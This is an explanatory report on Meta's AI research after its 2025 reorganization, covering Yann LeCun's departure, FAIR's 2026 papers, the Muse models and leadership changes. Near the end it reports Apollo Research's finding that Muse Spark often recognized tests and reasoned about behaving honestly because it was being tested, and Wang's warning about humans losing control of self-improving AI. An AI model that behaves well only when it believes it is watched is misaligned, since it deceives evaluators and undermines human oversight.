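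He founded AMI Labs. By 19 December the company had not yet launched, but it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, Smith reported. It later raised more than $1 billion, according to The Information.

LeCun told colleagues that Meta would be "a partner of the new company" and have access to its innovations. A person familiar with Meta's plans confirmed in November that it intended to form a partnership but said the two sides were still working out the details, according to the Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore. The plan suggests that Meta still saw some value in his research and that the two sides parted on workable terms.

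### Why he left when he did

LeCun had disagreed with Meta over LLMs long before MSL existed, as *Meta’s star AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to leave for own startup* notes, and he left to continue the research programme he had pursued at FAIR. Both facts suggest that he would have been unhappy with Meta's strategy even without Wang's reorganization.

But the disagreement alone doesn't explain why LeCun left when he did. He had stayed at Meta for more than two years after Zuckerberg made LLMs a priority in early 2023, and he was still publicly defending the separation between FAIR and the GenAI group in April 2025. The August memo weakened that separation by tying FAIR's work to TBD Lab's models. If The Information's sources are right, he began talking about quitting within weeks of the memo, by which time Meta had also tightened its rules on publication.

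The availability of outside funding probably also influenced LeCun's decision to leave. Investors were willing to discuss a valuation in the billions for a company with no product, so he could expect to fund research on world models without Meta. He might have left even if Zuckerberg had never hired Wang.

The most likely explanation is that LeCun's views on LLMs determined what he left to do, while the reorganization made him leave sooner. The evidence for the reorganization's effect is weaker, since it depends heavily on the order of events and on two unnamed people's account of what he said in September. He did not blame the reorganization in his announcement, but he was still an employee and hoping for a partnership with Meta, so he had good reasons to be polite.

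## FAIR's research and standing inside the division, August 2025 to December 2026

In August 2025 Wang asked FAIR to supply ideas for TBD Lab's language models, but he apparently did not turn the whole lab over to that task. Its work from the first half of 2026 includes a world model, a translation system for 1,600 languages and a model that predicts brain activity.

### What FAIR published

In June 2025, shortly before the reorganization, FAIR released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on video. Researchers hide parts of a clip, and the model predicts a numerical summary of the missing parts rather than their exact pixels. It can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun had long argued for this approach, called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

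*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video and scored 77.3% on a test of motion understanding, among the best results at the time. Researchers then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the results of a robot's actions. Robot arms using this version could plan movements for tasks they had not been trained on.

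Over the next few months Meta's researchers published several more models. DINOv3 and SAM 3 analyse images, and Omnilingual ASR transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages. FAIR's Code World Model, an LLM, came closest to what Wang had asked for. FAIR applied the idea of a world model to writing code, one of the main uses of LLMs, by training the model partly on records of how the values inside a running program change after each line. It published the weights for other researchers.

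The V-JEPA line continued in 2026 with V-JEPA 2.1, which aims for better "dense features", meaning accurate descriptions of each small region of a video. A machine needs these to outline an object, for example. *Human-JEPA* (2026), which adapts the method to video of people, explains how the training works. A "student" network sees only the visible patches of a clip. A "teacher" network, whose parameters are a running average of the student's, sees the whole clip. From the student's output, a third network tries to predict the teacher's description. Training reduces the sum of two errors:

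error on hidden patches + λ × error on visible patches

The number λ sets how much the second error counts. This error produces the dense features, because the model must also accurately describe the regions it can already see. *Human-JEPA* notes a weakness in this design: the targets for visible regions can drift during training because the teacher changes along with the student.

*Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) cites V-JEPA 2.1 as a paper by LeCun and eight others. Research on world models at Meta therefore still led to publications after he resigned. This is only weak evidence that the programme will last, since he and his co-authors may have done much of the work before he left.

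FAIR's translation research is closer to Meta's products. *Omnilingual MT* (Costa-jussà, 2026) presents the first machine translation system to support more than 1,600 languages, up from 200 in No Language Left Behind, an earlier Meta project. The FAIR team built two versions. One is an LLM based on Llama 3 that the team trained further on multilingual text, and it looks up relevant examples as it translates. The other uses an LLM as one component of a system with separate parts for reading the original and writing the translation.

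The team's models, which have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, all matched or beat a general-purpose LLM with 70 billion. The larger model could often understand a rare language but not write it coherently, while the specialized LLM could write many more rare languages. FAIR had taken an LLM from Meta's product group and used it for its own research, so ideas flowed in the opposite direction from the one Wang had described.

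TRIBE v2 is much further from anything Meta sells. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues trained it to predict how a person's brain will respond to video, sound and language (*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, 2026). They used over 1,000 hours of fMRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, from 720 people. The model can make predictions for new people and tasks, and is several times as accurate as the simpler linear models neuroscientists have traditionally used. It also reproduced the results of well-known experiments on vision and language, so researchers might be able to try an experiment on the model before paying for scanner time.

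TRIBE v2 lists "FAIR at Meta" as the affiliation of all eight authors, and the translation team gives the same affiliation. Nothing about TRIBE v2 suggests that it was meant to improve an LLM. Evidently, at least some of FAIR's staff could still do exploratory research and publish it.

But each of these three projects from 2026 extends an earlier one. They show that FAIR could continue existing research, but not that its researchers could still propose something new and risky and "just do it", as one of them said of the lab's early years.

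The papers are also weak evidence of how research was affected by the extra pre-publication review that The Information reported in 2025, because a paper that reviewers stop usually leaves no public trace. The review probably affected LLM research most.

### No credit for FAIR in Muse

Wang also wanted FAIR's ideas to reach Meta's own large models. Meta's account of the first of these gives no sign that they did.

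MSL released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Fortune (2026) called it the most tangible product yet of the reorganization. The model beat its main rivals on a difficult health benchmark, scoring 42.8%, but Meta acknowledged that it was weaker at coding and at long, multi-step tasks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as the first product of "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts" and credits MSL without mentioning FAIR.

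Meta wrote that it had spent nine months rebuilding its methods for pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic knowledge and abilities. It changed the model's architecture, the way training adjusts the parameters, and the selection of data. To test the new methods, its researchers trained a series of small models and measured how performance improved with more computing power. They concluded that they could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

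FAIR's ideas could have entered Muse through this kind of testing. But the rebuilding seems to have started in July 2025, nine months before the launch and before Wang gave FAIR its new task in August. Recruits Zuckerberg had just hired probably began it. *Muse Wonder*, the podcast Cheeky Pint's October 2026 interview with Zuckerberg and Wang about a later Muse model, described the creation of MSL as involving a "complete talent reboot".

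A contribution from FAIR seems most plausible in vision, where the lab has a long record. Muse Spark handles images as well as text, and Meta advertised the model's ability to recognize objects and answer questions about diagrams. In the interview, however, Zuckerberg attributed the models' visual skill to the large amount of visual data used in training and to Wang's early focus on vision.

FAIR may still have contributed. It is part of MSL, so credit to the division may include the lab, and companies rarely name individual teams when they launch a product. FAIR researchers may also have moved to TBD Lab and taken their methods with them. But Meta missed a good opportunity to show that its "innovation engine" worked.

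### Closed and open models

Meta did not publish Muse Spark's weights. It offered the model through the Meta AI app and website, and gave a few developers a private preview to build software with. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a "clean break" from Llama, and *Life After Llama* described it as a turn away from Meta's open-weights strategy. Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

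He kept that promise within months. On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it marketed as small enough for a personal computer. Meta published it under the Apache licence, which lets people modify a model and use it commercially. Muse Spark Open, an open-weight version of Muse Spark, followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at a time, so it takes less compute to run than its size suggests.

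Meta kept its first Muse model closed for about six months and then published a version of it, Muse Spark Open. The press has sometimes described the whole Muse family as open, which is less accurate. In September, before that release, Albergotti (2026) called Muse a "new family of open source AI models" in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*.

These decisions concerned the division's commercial models, and FAIR had not been in charge of Meta's main LLMs since 2023, so the decisions do not show how freely FAIR could publish. The lab published its translation research in March 2026, just before Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Likewise, the later release of Muse Glimmer does not show that Meta had relaxed its review of FAIR's papers.

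Meta was also less open about its methods for Muse than FAIR is in its papers. The launch post for Muse Spark names the parts of the training process that Meta improved but gives few details of the changes.

Meta has continued to promote outside use of its research models. In July 2026, Meta's *Reimagining Independence* described how the University of Pittsburgh was using SAM and DINO models in robotics for people with disabilities. Both model families predate the reorganization.

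### Who runs the lab

FAIR still existed under its own name in the first half of 2026, as the affiliations on its papers show. Its leadership and size are harder to establish.

In April 2026, Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* still named Robert Fergus as FAIR's leader, but the article may have been out of date, since it describes the four-group structure of August 2025. It also describes FAIR as pursuing long-term projects and "advanced machine intelligence", LeCun's old goal. BTW Media, covering the same restructuring, reported instead that Meta was repurposing FAIR to feed its work more directly into models. FAIR's 2026 papers fit Built In's description better, though they may represent only part of its staff's work.

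Meta appointed Dawn Song as vice president of AI research in June 2026. Song is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Virtue AI, a startup working on AI safety and security. Song may well have overseen FAIR, but the title alone does not establish this. Song's public priorities differed from those of a lab for open-ended research. In Hale (2026), *'The goal is not to replace humans'*, Song described the next frontier as "economically valuable" AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Jungco (2026), in *Meta’s New AI Research Chief Says AI Agents Must Prove Real Value*, reported Song's view that agents must be shown to do useful work.

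Meta had also hired other Virtue AI staff in June, but by early October it was letting them go. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, attributed the split to clashing work styles (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). It is unclear whether Song left too. If so, Song held the post for about four months, which would be little time to change FAIR's research even if the job included the lab.

TBD Lab, Wang's favoured group, lost people too. Andrew Tulloch, whom it had recruited in the autumn of 2025, was leaving by September 2026, even though he was one of the best-paid employees in the technology industry. A person briefed on the matter said he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse assistant.

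Wang was still Meta's chief AI officer in November 2026. The available evidence does not show whether Fergus, Zhao and Friedman also remained in their posts, whether Meta's layoffs and reassignments during 2026 affected FAIR, or how many researchers the lab still had. Published papers are a poor guide to its size, because a much smaller lab could still produce several good ones a year.

### Wang's warning

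Stone said that MSL remained focused on safety, alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and the risks of the most advanced models. Before the launch of Muse Spark, MSL's first Muse model, the outside safety group Apollo Research had found that it recognized tests more often than any other model the group had observed. It sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. A model that does this may behave worse in normal use than in testing. Meta's own follow-up found initial evidence that recognizing tests affected the model's behavior on a small number of alignment tests, none of them related to dangerous abilities. The company decided that this was no reason to delay the release.

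Wang gave a much broader warning on 22 November 2026. Levent Alpoge of Anthropic had just published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Wang responded on X that superintelligence would arrive soon and that how people reacted over the next year would have great consequences. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves, or over AI a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

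Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and criticized people in the industry for "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable. This is in some tension with his August 2025 memo, which opened by announcing that superintelligence was coming and reorganized FAIR to help build it. The headline of Euronews' *Claude cracks famous maths problem, prompting safety warning from Meta* (2026) attributed the warning to Meta, but Wang had posted it under his own name.

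LeCun, who founded FAIR, has long dismissed fears that AI will escape human control. He thinks engineers can design even very capable systems to stay within limits that people set, so he had little reason to see openness as dangerous. But if Wang acts on his warning, he would have a safety reason as well as a commercial one to restrict what the lab publishes.
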